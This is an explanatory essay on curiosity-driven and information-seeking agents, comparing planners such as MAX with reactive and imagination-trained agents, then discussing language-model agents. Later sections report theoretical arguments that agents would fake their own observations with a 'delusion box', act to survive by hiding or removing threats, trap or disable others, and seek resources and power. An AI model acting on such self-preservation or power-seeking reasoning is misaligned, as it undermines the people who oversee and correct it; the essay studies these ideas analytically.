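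Plan2Explore's actor network would still send the robot to the storeroom. The recording has changed the predictors that measure disagreement, but the actor learned its route earlier and does not use them when it acts. The owner could delete all five predictors after training, and the robot would drive the same way. MAX's agent on the chain, by contrast, would have no basis for choosing actions without its networks. Correcting Plan2Explore's mistake requires no more steps in the real environment, though, because another round of training in imagined rollouts is enough.

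A reactive robot with a bonus would also go to the storeroom, and it might return many times after learning resumed. Suppose each push moves its estimate of the door's value a tenth of the way toward the latest bonus, which is now zero. The estimate then takes 16 pushes to fall below the cupboard's 0.1 bits. It would take fewer if the program rescored old experience with the latest model, as the reactive version of MAX does.

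| Design | What chooses the next action | When behaviour should change |
|---|---|---|
| MAX on the chain; robot controllers that replan | A new search through the current models | At the next decision |
| MAX with simulated robots | A policy that the program rebuilds every 25 steps | Within 25 steps |
| Plan2Explore | A policy trained in imagined rollouts between episodes | After the next round of training, up to 1,000 steps later |
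| Reactive bonus | A policy trained on real steps | After more visits, or after rescoring |

An agent could pass the test without searching. Some reactive agents feed visit counts into their policy, and such an agent could turn away from the storeroom as soon as the count rose, without comparing any options. The test detects whether behaviour follows the agent's current predictions. Finding out whether the agent compared options also requires looking at its design.

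### What experiments have found

None of these works runs the whole test on an information-seeking agent, but several experiments cover parts of it.

In *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation*, Kauvar, Doyle and colleagues (2023) let Plan2Explore explore an empty simulated arena for 500,000 steps and then put a magenta ball near the centre. Animals investigate a new object quickly, and they do so sooner if it appears in a place they already know than if it was there from the start. Plan2Explore instead took ten times longer to interact with the ball when it was added late than when it was there from the start.

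Kauvar and colleagues traced the delay to how the world model's training data was sampled, although the delay also fits the prediction for a policy trained in imagination. The agent had observed the ball for tens of thousands of steps, but its world model still represented the ball badly because it trained on samples drawn evenly from all stored experience. If the store keeps everything, only about 2% of the samples can show the ball by 10,000 steps after it appears. When Kauvar and colleagues instead favoured experiences the agent had replayed least often or predicted worst, interaction with the ball improved more than sixfold, with seven runs of each version. Searching at every step would probably not have helped the original agent, since searching through a model that can't represent the ball would give the agent little reason to approach it.

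Tests with ordinary task rewards support this explanation. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) adapted a type of experiment that neuroscientists use on rodents and people. The agent controlled a simulated arm from images and could reach either of two targets. At first, target A was worth 4 points and target B was worth 2. Once the agent had learned to prefer A, the researchers cut A's reward to 1, confined the agent to a small zone around A and let it practise there. An agent that plans should be able to infer from this local experience that B is now the better choice from everywhere outside that zone.

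DreamerV2, a later version of the agent that trains Plan2Explore's policy, did not adapt, and neither did PlaNet, which searches through its world model each time it acts. When the agents kept their old data, their models continued to overestimate A's reward. After the researchers cleared the old data, the models learned A's new reward but forgot the rewards elsewhere. *The LoCA Regret* (2020) had used an earlier version of the test on MuZero, a game-playing system that also searches before every move, and found that MuZero fell well short of ideal.

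Small design details can matter more than whether an agent has a model. In a grid world, Wan and colleagues compared three planners that learned the original task equally well, but only one adapted to the new reward. Its model predicted one step at a time, and it kept updating its value estimates for states across the grid. Another planner used the same kind of model but updated only the value of the state it was in, so what it learned about A never changed its estimates beyond A's surroundings. The third also updated values across the grid, but its model predicted two steps at a time, and those predictions still assumed that the agent would behave as it had under the old reward.

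Later work fixed some of these failures. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) let DreamerV2 adapt by discarding old data only near newly collected data. Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, got PlaNet and Dreamer to adapt by using separate models for different parts of the environment.

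An agent that searches at every step therefore changes its behaviour at once only if its models have already learned the change. MAX met this condition on the chain because it retrained after every real step, so places it had tried soon lost their value. Shyam and colleagues plotted the last two episodes of one run, in which the agent planned routes to transitions it had not yet made. This is close to devaluation, although the agent's own exploration lowered the values, and nobody tested the agent with its learning frozen.

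Kim and colleagues changed a simulated car's goal after it had explored, without retraining its model. The car replans every tenth of a second by sampling 5,000 sequences of steering and speed commands, each covering the next second, and scoring them for speed, staying inside a boundary and expected information gain. For the new goal, the researchers dropped the information term, lowered the target speed, added a penalty for sliding too far sideways and lengthened the plans to 3.5 seconds. The car completed laps of a race track more often than cars whose models came from other ways of exploring. A car that had explored by looking only one step ahead could not complete a lap.

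In such a controller, the goal is a term in a formula that the program evaluates at every decision, so a designer can remove the curiosity between one decision and the next. The experiment doesn't isolate that ability, because the researchers also switched to a smoother version of the controller for racing and used a single random seed. They later penalised uncertainty instead of rewarding it, and the car slowed down before a large bump and went round it. But for that test they had extended the model to read the terrain and retrained it.

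### Does the agent hold curiosity as a goal?

Plan2Explore also lets the designer replace curiosity, but Sekar and colleagues do this by keeping the world model and training a separate actor for the task. The curiosity was therefore in the code that computes the reward and in the exploration actor trained on that reward, not in the world model.

If the designer deleted the reward computation but left the exploration actor running, the actor would keep going to places that used to be uncertain, like a rat that keeps pressing a lever after a full meal. If the designer deleted the information score from MAX's search on the chain, MAX would stop seeking information at the next step. The goal is therefore easiest to remove from the design whose choices depend on it most directly.

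Being replaceable does not by itself show that an agent lacks a goal. A meal removes a rat's hunger, but the rat still wanted food before it ate. It does matter which part of the system has the goal. Plan2Explore as a whole, including its training program, pursues information. It finds where its models disagree, trains an actor to go there, and starts again when the disagreement shifts. The actor is the only part that chooses actions during an episode, and it follows the result of that process, like a driver following directions that somebody worked out the night before.

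MAX in the chain is the best case for calling any of these agents deliberate. It considers alternative courses of action, predicts what it would learn from each, takes the best and reconsiders after every observation, which is more than psychologists require as evidence that a rat is goal-directed.

There are two serious objections to calling the information-seeking deliberate. The first is that the agent can revise its estimate of where information lies but can't evaluate whether the information is worth having, because the designer fixed that. This objection is weaker than it looks, since a rat doesn't choose to be hungry either, yet its search for food can be deliberate. The second is that MAX plans with fixed beliefs, so it can't form the plan "read the sign, then decide which wing to visit", and much human deliberation consists of finding something out before deciding. On the narrow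 definition, MAX on the chain and the controllers that replan at every step still count as deliberate, while Plan2Explore counts only during training.

### Language models that choose a test

Unlike these agents, a language model can, before it acts, write down what it doesn't know, list possible explanations and name a test that would tell them apart. A program built around the model can then use the list to calculate the expected information gain of each question. Suppose the robot's parcel scanner fails, and the model lists eight equally likely faults, four electrical and four mechanical. The expected gain is 1 bit for asking whether the fault is electrical and 0.54 bits for asking whether the lens is loose, which is one of the mechanical faults, so the program asks the electrical question.

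If a technician then mentions that the fault is mechanical, the expected information gain of the electrical question drops to zero and that of the lens question rises to 0.81 bits. The program immediately switches questions without retraining. Such an agent would fit the narrow definition of deliberate, and it would pass a devaluation test as long as the model's list and probabilities were updated to match the evidence.

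A model's written reasons are weaker evidence that its information-seeking is deliberate. Schulz and Scheuber studied claims that language models have states such as anxiety, and argue that a model can produce the expected behaviour by extrapolating from training text that describes how people behave in such states. They audited 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced comparable states in them, and none had ruled this explanation out. The same doubt applies to curiosity, because many books describe scientists and detectives who admit ignorance and devise a test. It does not apply to MAX, which was not trained on such books.

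In a devaluation test by description, the experimenter tells the model that the answer is already known, and the model could drop the question simply because people in stories do. Schulz and Scheuber's distinction between description and consequences suggests a better test, in which the model learns through the consequences of its own actions that the question no longer yields anything, without being told so in its input.

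### Sampling and curiosity

In the position paper *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2026) argue that current language-model agents explore by random sampling rather than out of curiosity. The model's weights stay fixed while the agent works. A program can make the model's output more random, generate many answers and keep the best, or search a tree of reasoning steps. They argue that these techniques change how the program samples from the model, or what text the model reads, but not the model's predictions about the environment.

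They would reserve the word "curious" for systems that meet four requirements, and they propose a behavioural test for each:

- **Predict the environment.** The agent predicts the result of an action before taking it, and the experimenter scores the prediction against what happens.
- **Update from interaction.** After a fixed set of observations, the agent's predictions of other results improve more than those of a control agent that did not receive them.
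- **Act to learn.** Among actions of similar value for the task, the agent prefers the more informative one, and the preference disappears when the experimenter removes the curiosity signal.
- **Retain the improvement.** The agent's predictions stay accurate after a reset that clears the text it is working from but keeps its stored memory. They get worse if the reset clears both.

Open-ended curiosity also requires the agent to choose for itself what to investigate. The test for acting to learn is the most similar to devaluation, because it checks whether the agent's choice depends on the information it expects to gain.

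Many existing systems fail one of these requirements by design. Some reward a model for varied answers, which measures the model's output rather than how the environment responds. Others store lessons or reusable skills from earlier attempts but don't score predictions, so they have no signal to steer them toward informative actions. The AI Scientist, which generates and tests research hypotheses, and AlphaEvolve, which evolves programs toward a higher score, work on problems set by people. Amayuelas and colleagues praise the results of such systems, so their judgment concerns how the systems search, not how much they discover.

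The main objection is that a language model does learn while it works, because its predictions improve as its input fills with results. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this may satisfy the requirements to predict and to update. But they reply that the model still doesn't choose actions for what it would learn from them, and that it loses what it learned when the text drops out of its input. They argue that no change in prompting or sampling can fix either problem.

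That last claim seems too strong. WorldLLM, one of their examples of success, never changes the model's weights. It keeps hypotheses about the environment in plain language, revises them as results come in, and uses signals from them to drive its actions. A program that made a fixed model compare hypotheses before every action, as in the scanner example, could also act to gain information.

Curiosity and deliberateness are also different properties. Amayuelas and colleagues count SENSEI, an agent that uses GPT-4's judgments of what is interesting, as an example of proper curiosity. But SENSEI acts through a trained exploration policy, so it should respond to devaluation as slowly as Plan2Explore. An agent that weighs its hypotheses, runs the most informative test and forgets everything when the conversation ends is deliberate, but it fails the requirement for curiosity that it retain what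 it learned.

### Rewards for information in training

Much of the work on information-seeking language models rewards information during training, after the model has acted. *What You Think is What You See* uses a method called GLANCE to train a small model that reads images and text. At each turn, the model writes what it sees, its reasoning, a prediction of what will happen next and an action. A small extra network converts the model's internal state at the end of the prediction into the format of image features. The curiosity reward is the distance between the result and the features of the next image.

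This extra network soon learned a superficial match, and the reward vanished while the model still had much to learn. The researchers called this "curiosity drain" and countered it by resetting the network's weights whenever the reward stopped changing. On five kinds of task, including box-pushing puzzles and navigation, the average score rose from 0.81 to 0.86 when the task rewards were frequent and from 0.76 to 0.80 when they were rare. The program can compute the curiosity reward only after the next image arrives, so it is a reactive bonus for prediction error, although the paper describes the method as active exploration. The model writes one prediction before it acts and does not compare how much it would learn from different actions.

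Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, reward a model for searches that help it answer a question. Their program samples many answers with and without the retrieved text, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and estimates how probable each group is. They start from the fall in uncertainty but do not use it as the reward, because a model can become confidently wrong. Suppose two answers are equally likely, and a misleading page makes the model 95% sure of the wrong one. Uncertainty falls by 0.71 bits, even though the search made the model less likely to answer correctly.

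Hu and colleagues instead reward the rise in the logarithm of the correct answer's probability, which here gives a penalty of 3.3 bits. With this reward, the model did up to 5.4% better on average than strong rivals that also retrieve text. The program can compute the reward only in training because it needs the correct answer. Hu and colleagues define expected information gain as a guide for choosing the next action, but the trained model does not calculate it when it decides what to look up.

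For each action the phone agent takes in *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a model predicts a description of the next screen. The program measures information as the difference between that prediction and the model's description of the screen that appears, and adds up these differences for each app. When the total passes a threshold, the agent looks up documentation, source code and records of earlier attempts, and condenses them into a reference card for the app. On AndroidWorld, a set of 116 phone tasks, the cards raised the success rate by 6 percentage points on average. With GPT-5 the agent reached 88.8%, the highest score on the benchmark's leaderboard in October 2025.

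The designer can change this agent's behaviour immediately by adjusting the threshold. But the agent looks things up because it has been surprised, without estimating what it will learn from the documents, so it would consult an empty manual as readily as a full one.

| System | When the program measures information | What the measure affects |
|---|---|---|
| *What You Think is What You See* | After the next image, in training | The model's later habits |
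| Hu and colleagues | After the search, in training | The model's later habits |
| Li and colleagues | After the next screen, in use | Whether to consult documents now |
| Program that compares hypotheses | Before the action, in use | Which action to take now |

Only the last row fits the narrow definition. A system trained in one of the other ways might still have learned to weigh its options internally, as a very capable model may do without a special program around it. Amayuelas and colleagues say that in such cases curiosity "has not been demonstrated", which does not mean it is absent.

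Success on a benchmark does not show that an agent seeks information deliberately. Amayuelas and colleagues note that tests of automated discovery, such as DiscoveryWorld and MLAgentBench, mostly score the outcome and do not record whether the agent's predictions improved during the task. An agent can get the same score by trying many things, recalling its training data or choosing informative experiments. They also cite a 2026 study by Engländer and colleagues, which found that language-model agents often discover useful information in their environment and then fail to act on it.

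## Does it find and use means to learn more?

An agent sometimes needs something else before it can learn more, such as more speed, a new skill or a charged battery. A reactive agent finds these means only by luck or practice. A planner can include them in its plan if its model predicts what they make possible. In experiments, agents that plan toward information have built up speed and learned to handle objects. In theory, they would also gather resources or protect themselves.

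### Building up speed

The simplest case is an underpowered car in a valley. Its engine is too weak to climb the hill directly, so the car has to swing back and forth between the two sides to build up speed. Shyam and colleagues gave MAX control of this car with no task reward. In its first episode of exploration, MAX swung the car up and down the sides of the valley and reached the top. The car's path formed a spiral on a chart of position against speed, and in later episodes MAX drove new spirals through the gaps between the old ones.

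The agent had no reward for speed or for reaching the top. It drove away from the hill because its model predicted that this would lead to combinations of position and speed for which its networks made different predictions. However, the early swings were also new to the agent, so it probably gained information all the way up. The run therefore doesn't show that MAX would give up information now to gain more later. Little and Sommer's planner comes closer to doing that, because it crossed familiar rooms in a maze to reach unfamiliar ones.

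Shyam and colleagues present the car as an illustration and don't compare it with other agents. The later test by Caron and colleagues is firmer evidence because their planner usually reached the top, while a reactive agent with the same reward never did.

### Playing with blocks

In *Curious Exploration via Structured World Models Yields Zero-Shot Object Manipulation*, Sancaktar, Blaes and Martius (2022) let a simulated robot arm play with blocks. Their agent, CEE-US, searches at every step for the actions that lead to the most disagreement among its ensemble of models. The models are graph neural networks, which represent each block as a separate object and learn how pairs of objects affect each other.

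The arm was repeatedly moving a block after about 16,000 steps and picking blocks up after about 60,000. By 100,000 steps it was often throwing and flipping them and moving several at once. Three agents that trained an exploration policy on real steps rarely touched a block, even after 600,000 steps. One of these agents was also rewarded for ensemble disagreement, but only one step at a time.

After the play phase, the researchers replaced the disagreement score with a task reward. Without further training, the arm could stack, throw and flip blocks. It had learned this from about six and a half hours of simulated play.

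The arm grasped blocks as a means to learn more. A block in the air can do things that a block on the ground can't, so the networks' predictions about it are likely to differ, and the arm has to grasp the block to lift it. Sancaktar and colleagues note that the planning horizon limits how complex such behaviour can become.

The model mattered as well as the planning. In a simpler world, where the agent pushes objects around a floor, the graph networks' disagreement was concentrated around the objects after 25 rounds of play. Ordinary networks needed more than 100 rounds, and their disagreement was also high at the walls. After 100 rounds, CEE-US could bring 70% of the objects to a target, compared with 8% for the same planner with ordinary networks. After 250 rounds, both managed about 90%. By building separate objects into the model, the designers had steered the agent toward the parts of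 its world that were worth manipulating.

The arm could also throw a block out of its reach. An agent that wanted to keep learning from its blocks would avoid this, unless it expected to get them back. The researchers measured how often the arm moved, flipped and lifted blocks, which doesn't show whether it tried to keep them within reach.

### Who asked for the skill?

Curiosity can lead an agent to discover a skill without making it reliable at that skill. In *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models*, Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues (2021) built an agent called LEXA by training two policies inside one world model. The *explorer* seeks states where an ensemble of models disagrees in its predictions, much as Plan2Explore does. The *achiever* takes images from the agent's past experience as goals and is rewarded for reaching them.

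In a simulated kitchen with a kettle, a light switch and cabinets, the better version of LEXA reached 37.5% of the test goals, and the best competing method reached 0.2%. In a scene with two bins and two blocks, the figures were 69% and 35%. LEXA's explorer sometimes completed a test task by accident. It came across the harder tasks, which involve several objects, much more often than a method that explores by setting itself goals similar to what it has already seen.

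Good exploration alone did not produce reliable skills. When Mendonca and colleagues paired LEXA's explorer with two other methods of learning skills, neither reached a single goal in the kitchen. LEXA's reliable skills came from the achiever, which the designers added and rewarded separately. The explorer did not choose to practise opening cabinets in order to look inside them.

Tools raise the same difficulty. The agent in SENSEI, by Sancaktar and colleagues, opened doors with keys, but holding a key already scored as interesting, so it had a reason to pick one up even if it never used it.

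The survival game Craftax does involve making tools. Keller and colleagues let each of their agents explore it for 5 million steps, then tested how well the agent's world model supported the game's own tasks. The best agent got 51% of the score of an agent trained on those tasks, and its exploration had probably included a fair amount of gathering and crafting. Many of the agents rewarded for control or for variety did no better than random exploration. The test measures how useful the experience was afterwards, so it can't show whether any agent gathered materials to find out what a tool does.

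In some cases, curiosity affects how quickly an agent acquires skills more than which skills it ends up with. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) varied how many of a robot's senses counted toward its curiosity. It reports that the robot learned faster with more curiosity, but that a robot with none eventually generalised about as well.

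Some designers avoid the method on physical robots. *PlayWorld* (2026) describes a system that learns a video world model from robot play. Its designers used an existing robot policy to produce varied play rather than rewarding the robot for model uncertainty, because that signal can be unstable while the robot is running and its drift makes monitoring and safety harder.

### Watching things or pinning them down

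MAX and Plan2Explore seek information about how the environment works (*model information gain*). An agent can also seek information about its present situation (*state information gain*), as in active inference. Which kind it seeks affects whether it tries to control its surroundings.

Suppose staff wheel a trolley at random among four rooms, so that at every step it is equally likely to be in any of them. The robot can see all four rooms from one spot, and it can lock the trolley's wheels. It already knows how the trolley and the lock behave.

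| What the designer rewards | Watching the trolley | Locking its wheels |
|---|---|---|
| Learning how the trolley moves | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Finding out where the trolley is now | 2 bits at every step | 0 bits from then on |
| Keeping beliefs about its position settled | Low reward | High reward |

MAX would ignore the trolley. An agent rewarded for information about the state would watch it and leave the wheels unlocked, because a moving trolley provides new information at every step. Only an agent rewarded for having settled beliefs would have a reason to lock the wheels.

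Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Information is Power*, tested rewards of this kind in three simulated worlds. In the first, the agent sees a small patch of a two-room area and can tag moving dots to stop them. The second is an arena from the video game Doom, where the agent turns on the spot and can shoot approaching monsters. The third is a room with a bouncing box that the agent can freeze or trap.

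The agent rewarded for state information found the moving objects and watched them, but it did not stop them. In the Doom arena, it turned until a monster was close and then kept the camera on it. Two other agents controlled the objects. One received more reward the closer its current belief was to the average of its beliefs so far in the episode. It tagged the dots, shot the monsters and froze the box. The other combined a similar reward with the one for state information. It tended to trap the box against a wall without freezing it, so the box kept bouncing between the wall and the agent. Rhinehart and colleagues suspect that the agent let the box move because the movement still gave it information.

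Of these experiments, that last case comes closest to an agent using control to gain information, although the agent was also rewarded directly for stability. None of the agents planned in imagined rollouts, since their control policies learned from real steps. The designers set a separate policy, rewarded for model information gain, to collect data to improve the world model. The comparison used three training runs for each reward.

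The researchers warn that a robot rewarded for being certain could learn to trap or disable other robots, and could trap or destroy living things, unless it expected cooperation to leave it more certain. The warning doesn't apply in the same way to MAX or Plan2Explore, which stop getting reward from an object once they understand it, even if it keeps moving. But an information-seeking agent could still do damage by experimenting. Rhinehart and colleagues point out that an agent rewarded for state information may set off chaotic events because it can learn from them.

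Researchers can also reward an agent for control itself. *Empowerment* measures how much an agent's actions can determine what it observes later. An empowered robot can bring about many distinguishable outcomes, such as entering any of several unlocked rooms. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) compared rewards for novelty, information gain and empowerment, and found that information gain led to more thorough exploration than novelty. If an agent is rewarded for empowerment, its pursuit of control is not evidence that it needs control in order to learn.

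### A box that fakes observations

An agent that controlled its own senses would have a shortcut to many goals. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined a *delusion box*, a device between the agent and its environment that the agent can program to replace its observations with any others. They compared four idealised agents, which are uncomputable but choose the best actions for their goals.

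- The *reinforcement-learning agent* programs the box to show it the maximum reward at every step. If it normally gets half the maximum, it does this no later than when it is two-thirds sure that the box exists.
- The *goal-seeking agent* programs the box to produce the observations that count as success, because that is quicker than achieving the goal.
- The *prediction-seeking agent*, which wants to guess its next observation correctly, programs the box to show something predictable.
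- The *knowledge-seeking agent* wants to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can. Observations that it has written itself rule out nothing about the world beyond the box, so it does not keep using the box.

In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, an interview by MIRI, a research institute that studies risks from advanced AI, Orseau gives the reason more simply. An agent can't create new knowledge by manipulating its environment, because it already knows what it would put there. Orseau thinks gaining knowledge may be the only non-trivial goal an agent cannot fake. Orseau acknowledges that the agent in the 2011 paper could stare at television static forever.

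Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and support them with "arguments", since they don't prove all of them rigorously. Their argument about the knowledge-seeker is about an agent that already knows its environment fully when it chooses its actions. They expect the version that has to learn its environment to behave similarly.

The argument also assumes that the agent can foresee the effect of its own program, which a real ensemble might not be able to do. If a robot could feed its camera the output of a program too complicated for its networks to learn, the networks might keep making different predictions, and the robot would be rewarded for disagreement it had caused itself. Nobody has tested MAX or Plan2Explore with a delusion box, so they may not share the ideal agent's immunity to it.

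### Staying intact in order to learn

Ring and Orseau then made their agents mortal by letting the environment overwrite an agent's program. The reinforcement-learning agent comes to act as if its only aim were to survive, because once the box gives it the maximum reward forever, all it can lose is the program that operates the box. The prediction-seeker behaves similarly. The goal-seeker might look for a safe state in which to remain deluded, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating.

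The knowledge-seeker also has to stay intact, because a damaged agent can't choose informative actions. But survival isn't enough, since an agent that survives in a sealed room learns nothing. The knowledge-seeker therefore keeps exploring, though the threat of death makes it "somewhat more timorous".

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter show that their later version of the agent, which does not treat noise as information, avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. This self-protection is a means to learn more, because there is nothing to learn in a trap where every observation is the same whatever the agent does. An agent designed only to predict well might enter such a trap because its observations there would be easy to predict.

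A made-up example shows how cautious such an agent would be. Suppose a robot could still learn 20 bits in the rest of the building. Suppose also that an unlit shaft is equally likely to be a ramp to a basement, where the robot could learn another 10 bits, or a drop that would wreck it without its learning anything from the fall.

| Plan | Expected information |
|---|---|
| Enter the shaft first | 0.5 × (10 + 20) = 15 bits |
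| Explore the building and never enter | 20 bits |
| Explore the building, then enter | 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 25 bits |

The best plan leaves the shaft until last, so the robot protects itself at first and takes the risk only once it has nothing else to learn.

MAX probably wouldn't reason this way. The ideal agent begins with every computable hypothesis, including those in which a fall is fatal. MAX's networks learn only from their data, so if the robot has never fallen, they have no basis for predicting that a fall would end its learning. The networks' predictions about the shaft probably differ, which would lead MAX to explore it. In a simulator, the robot would also start again in the next episode.

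### How thorough exploration ends

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that an *asymptotically optimal* reinforcement learning agent will, with probability 1, end up either destroyed or incapacitated. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in any computable environment, it eventually does as well as any agent could from the position it has reached.

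The proof first shows that the agent has to keep trying everything. Suppose it has pressed a red button 1,000 times without benefit and then stops for good. There is a computable environment that matches everything the agent has observed but gives it the maximum reward forever after the 1,001st press. An agent that stops would do badly in that environment, so it can't be asymptotically optimal. The same argument applies to the 1,002nd press. One of the three recalls wondering as a child whether jumping from a great enough height would lead to flight, and being bothered that there was no safe way to find out.

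Now suppose some sequence of actions would destroy the agent with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ each time. After $n$ separate tries, the chance that it has survived is at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, the agent has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 tries, and that chance approaches zero as the tries continue. The agent avoids destruction only if it stops having opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call that state incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world that has no way to destroy itself must have lost most of its abilities.

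The theorem assumes that the true environment doesn't offer near-maximum reward forever, since an agent in such an environment could reasonably stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues add that the result holds for all existing asymptotically optimal agents even without this assumption. Two of these agents, BayesExp and Inq, choose their exploratory actions exactly as Orseau's knowledge-seeker does.

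This is compatible with the claim that a knowledge-seeker avoids traps, because the two results concern different requirements. Asymptotic optimality must hold in every computable environment, however improbable, so the agent can never dismiss the 1,001st press. A knowledge-seeker weighs environments by their probability, so it can leave the button alone if the next press is very unlikely to teach it anything and might destroy it.

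BayesExp and Inq also seek knowledge only in bursts, which are timed to satisfy the guarantee about reward. Within a burst, the agent maximises what it will learn by the end, so it loses nothing if it is destroyed on the last step. A permanent knowledge-seeker would count all the information it could no longer gain.

The knowledge-seeker avoids traps it recognises, because it gives them no value, but it may still not survive. It can walk into a trap it considers unlikely, and the robot in the example eventually enters the shaft.

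An agent that weighs probabilities may stop exploring altogether. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent that can always take half a point. Its alternative gives nothing until some unknown date, and a full point every time after that. At the start, trying the alternative immediately has an expected discounted value of 0.5875 points per step, compared with 0.5 for the safe choice. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, further tries are no longer worth giving up half a point each. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable to stop when exploration is dangerous.

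*Mentee*, another proposed agent, finds a safer means of learning. Instead of exploring on its own, it hands control to a mentor, such as a person, and it does so more often when it expects to gain more information. In the long run, it provably performs at least as well as the mentor and hands over control less and less. In a simple environment with permanent dangers, it outperformed both its mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents. Its safety depends on the mentor, though, so the designers have to find one who will not take fatal risks.

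### Would an information-seeker want resources?

*Instrumental convergence* is the argument that agents with very different goals would want some of the same means, such as money, energy, computing power and continued existence, because these help with almost any goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) formalises this argument for agents that make a series of choices. One result lends some support to the idea that agents would tend to acquire resources, but only if resources help an agent whatever its goal, which the author regards as a considerable idealisation.

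An agent that seeks information seems to have reason to acquire better sensors, more energy and access to more places, since all of these increase what it can learn. Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, argues that curiosity "creates pressure for *capability expansion*". If an agent's sensors, body, memory or computing power limit how fast it learns, it should prefer to improve whichever limits it most, as long as this doesn't use too many resources. Csaky's formal agent is rewarded for learning progress, is penalized for using observation, action, computation and memory, and can modify its own sensors and actuators.

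Csaky usefully specifies that the hypothesis would fail if an agent never invested in better sensors despite clear gains, or kept investing no matter how many resources it used. Csaky has a plan for experiments but no results yet. MAX and Plan2Explore can't be used to test the hypothesis, because they have no actions that change their own sensors, memory or networks.

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) goes further and argues that power-seeking can arise directly from a drive to reduce uncertainty and keep options open, even when power brings no extra reward. The argument is about an idealised agent with unlimited computing power and memory, whose hypotheses include the true environment. The experiments in *Information is Power* give some reason to doubt it, because the agent that sought only state information did not try to control anything. How an information-seeking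 agent treats its surroundings depends on which uncertainty it wants to reduce.

The philosopher David Thorstad objects that arguments from instrumental convergence conflate several claims. Resources may help an agent reach its goals, but it does not follow that the agent will seek resources, let alone that it will seek them to the point where people lose control.

Suppose a robot has enough charge for 10 moves, and each move into unexplored territory gives it 1 bit of information. A charger is 4 moves away along a route the robot already knows, and a full battery lasts 40 moves.

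| Steps the planner looks ahead | Explore now | Charge first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 bits | 6 bits |
| 14 | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| 44 | 10 bits | 40 bits |

Charging lets the robot learn far more in the long run, but a planner that looks no more than 14 steps ahead has no reason to prefer it. A longer horizon helps only if the model also predicts that the robot will stop when the battery is flat. So whether the robot charges depends on its horizon and its model as well as its goal.

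Information can run out, unlike a reward for delivering parcels. Cohen and colleagues note that if an agent's starting beliefs have finite entropy, it can learn only a finite amount. A robot that knows the building perfectly has no use for another charge, unless the charge would let it reach somewhere new. The argument that these agents will seek resources is therefore strongest in a large environment.

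None of the experiments with trained agents measured whether an information-seeker gathered resources or protected itself to learn more later, so they don't answer this question. Most of the simulators gave the agents no resources that could run out, and they undid any damage at the start of the next episode. Craftax is an exception because a player can starve, but Keller and colleagues measured how well the world models transferred to tasks, not what the agents did to stay alive. In the Doom arena, the agent rewarded for state information kept the approaching monsters in view and seldom shot them. This is weak evidence against self-protection, because the agent learned from real steps and did not plan.

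The designers could test this directly on the robot with the battery. They would let the battery run down, give no reward for charging, and make sure the robot already knew where the charger was and how to get there. They could then compare two copies of the robot, one in a building full of unexplored rooms and one in a building it knew completely. If only the first copy went to charge, it would be charging in order to learn more.
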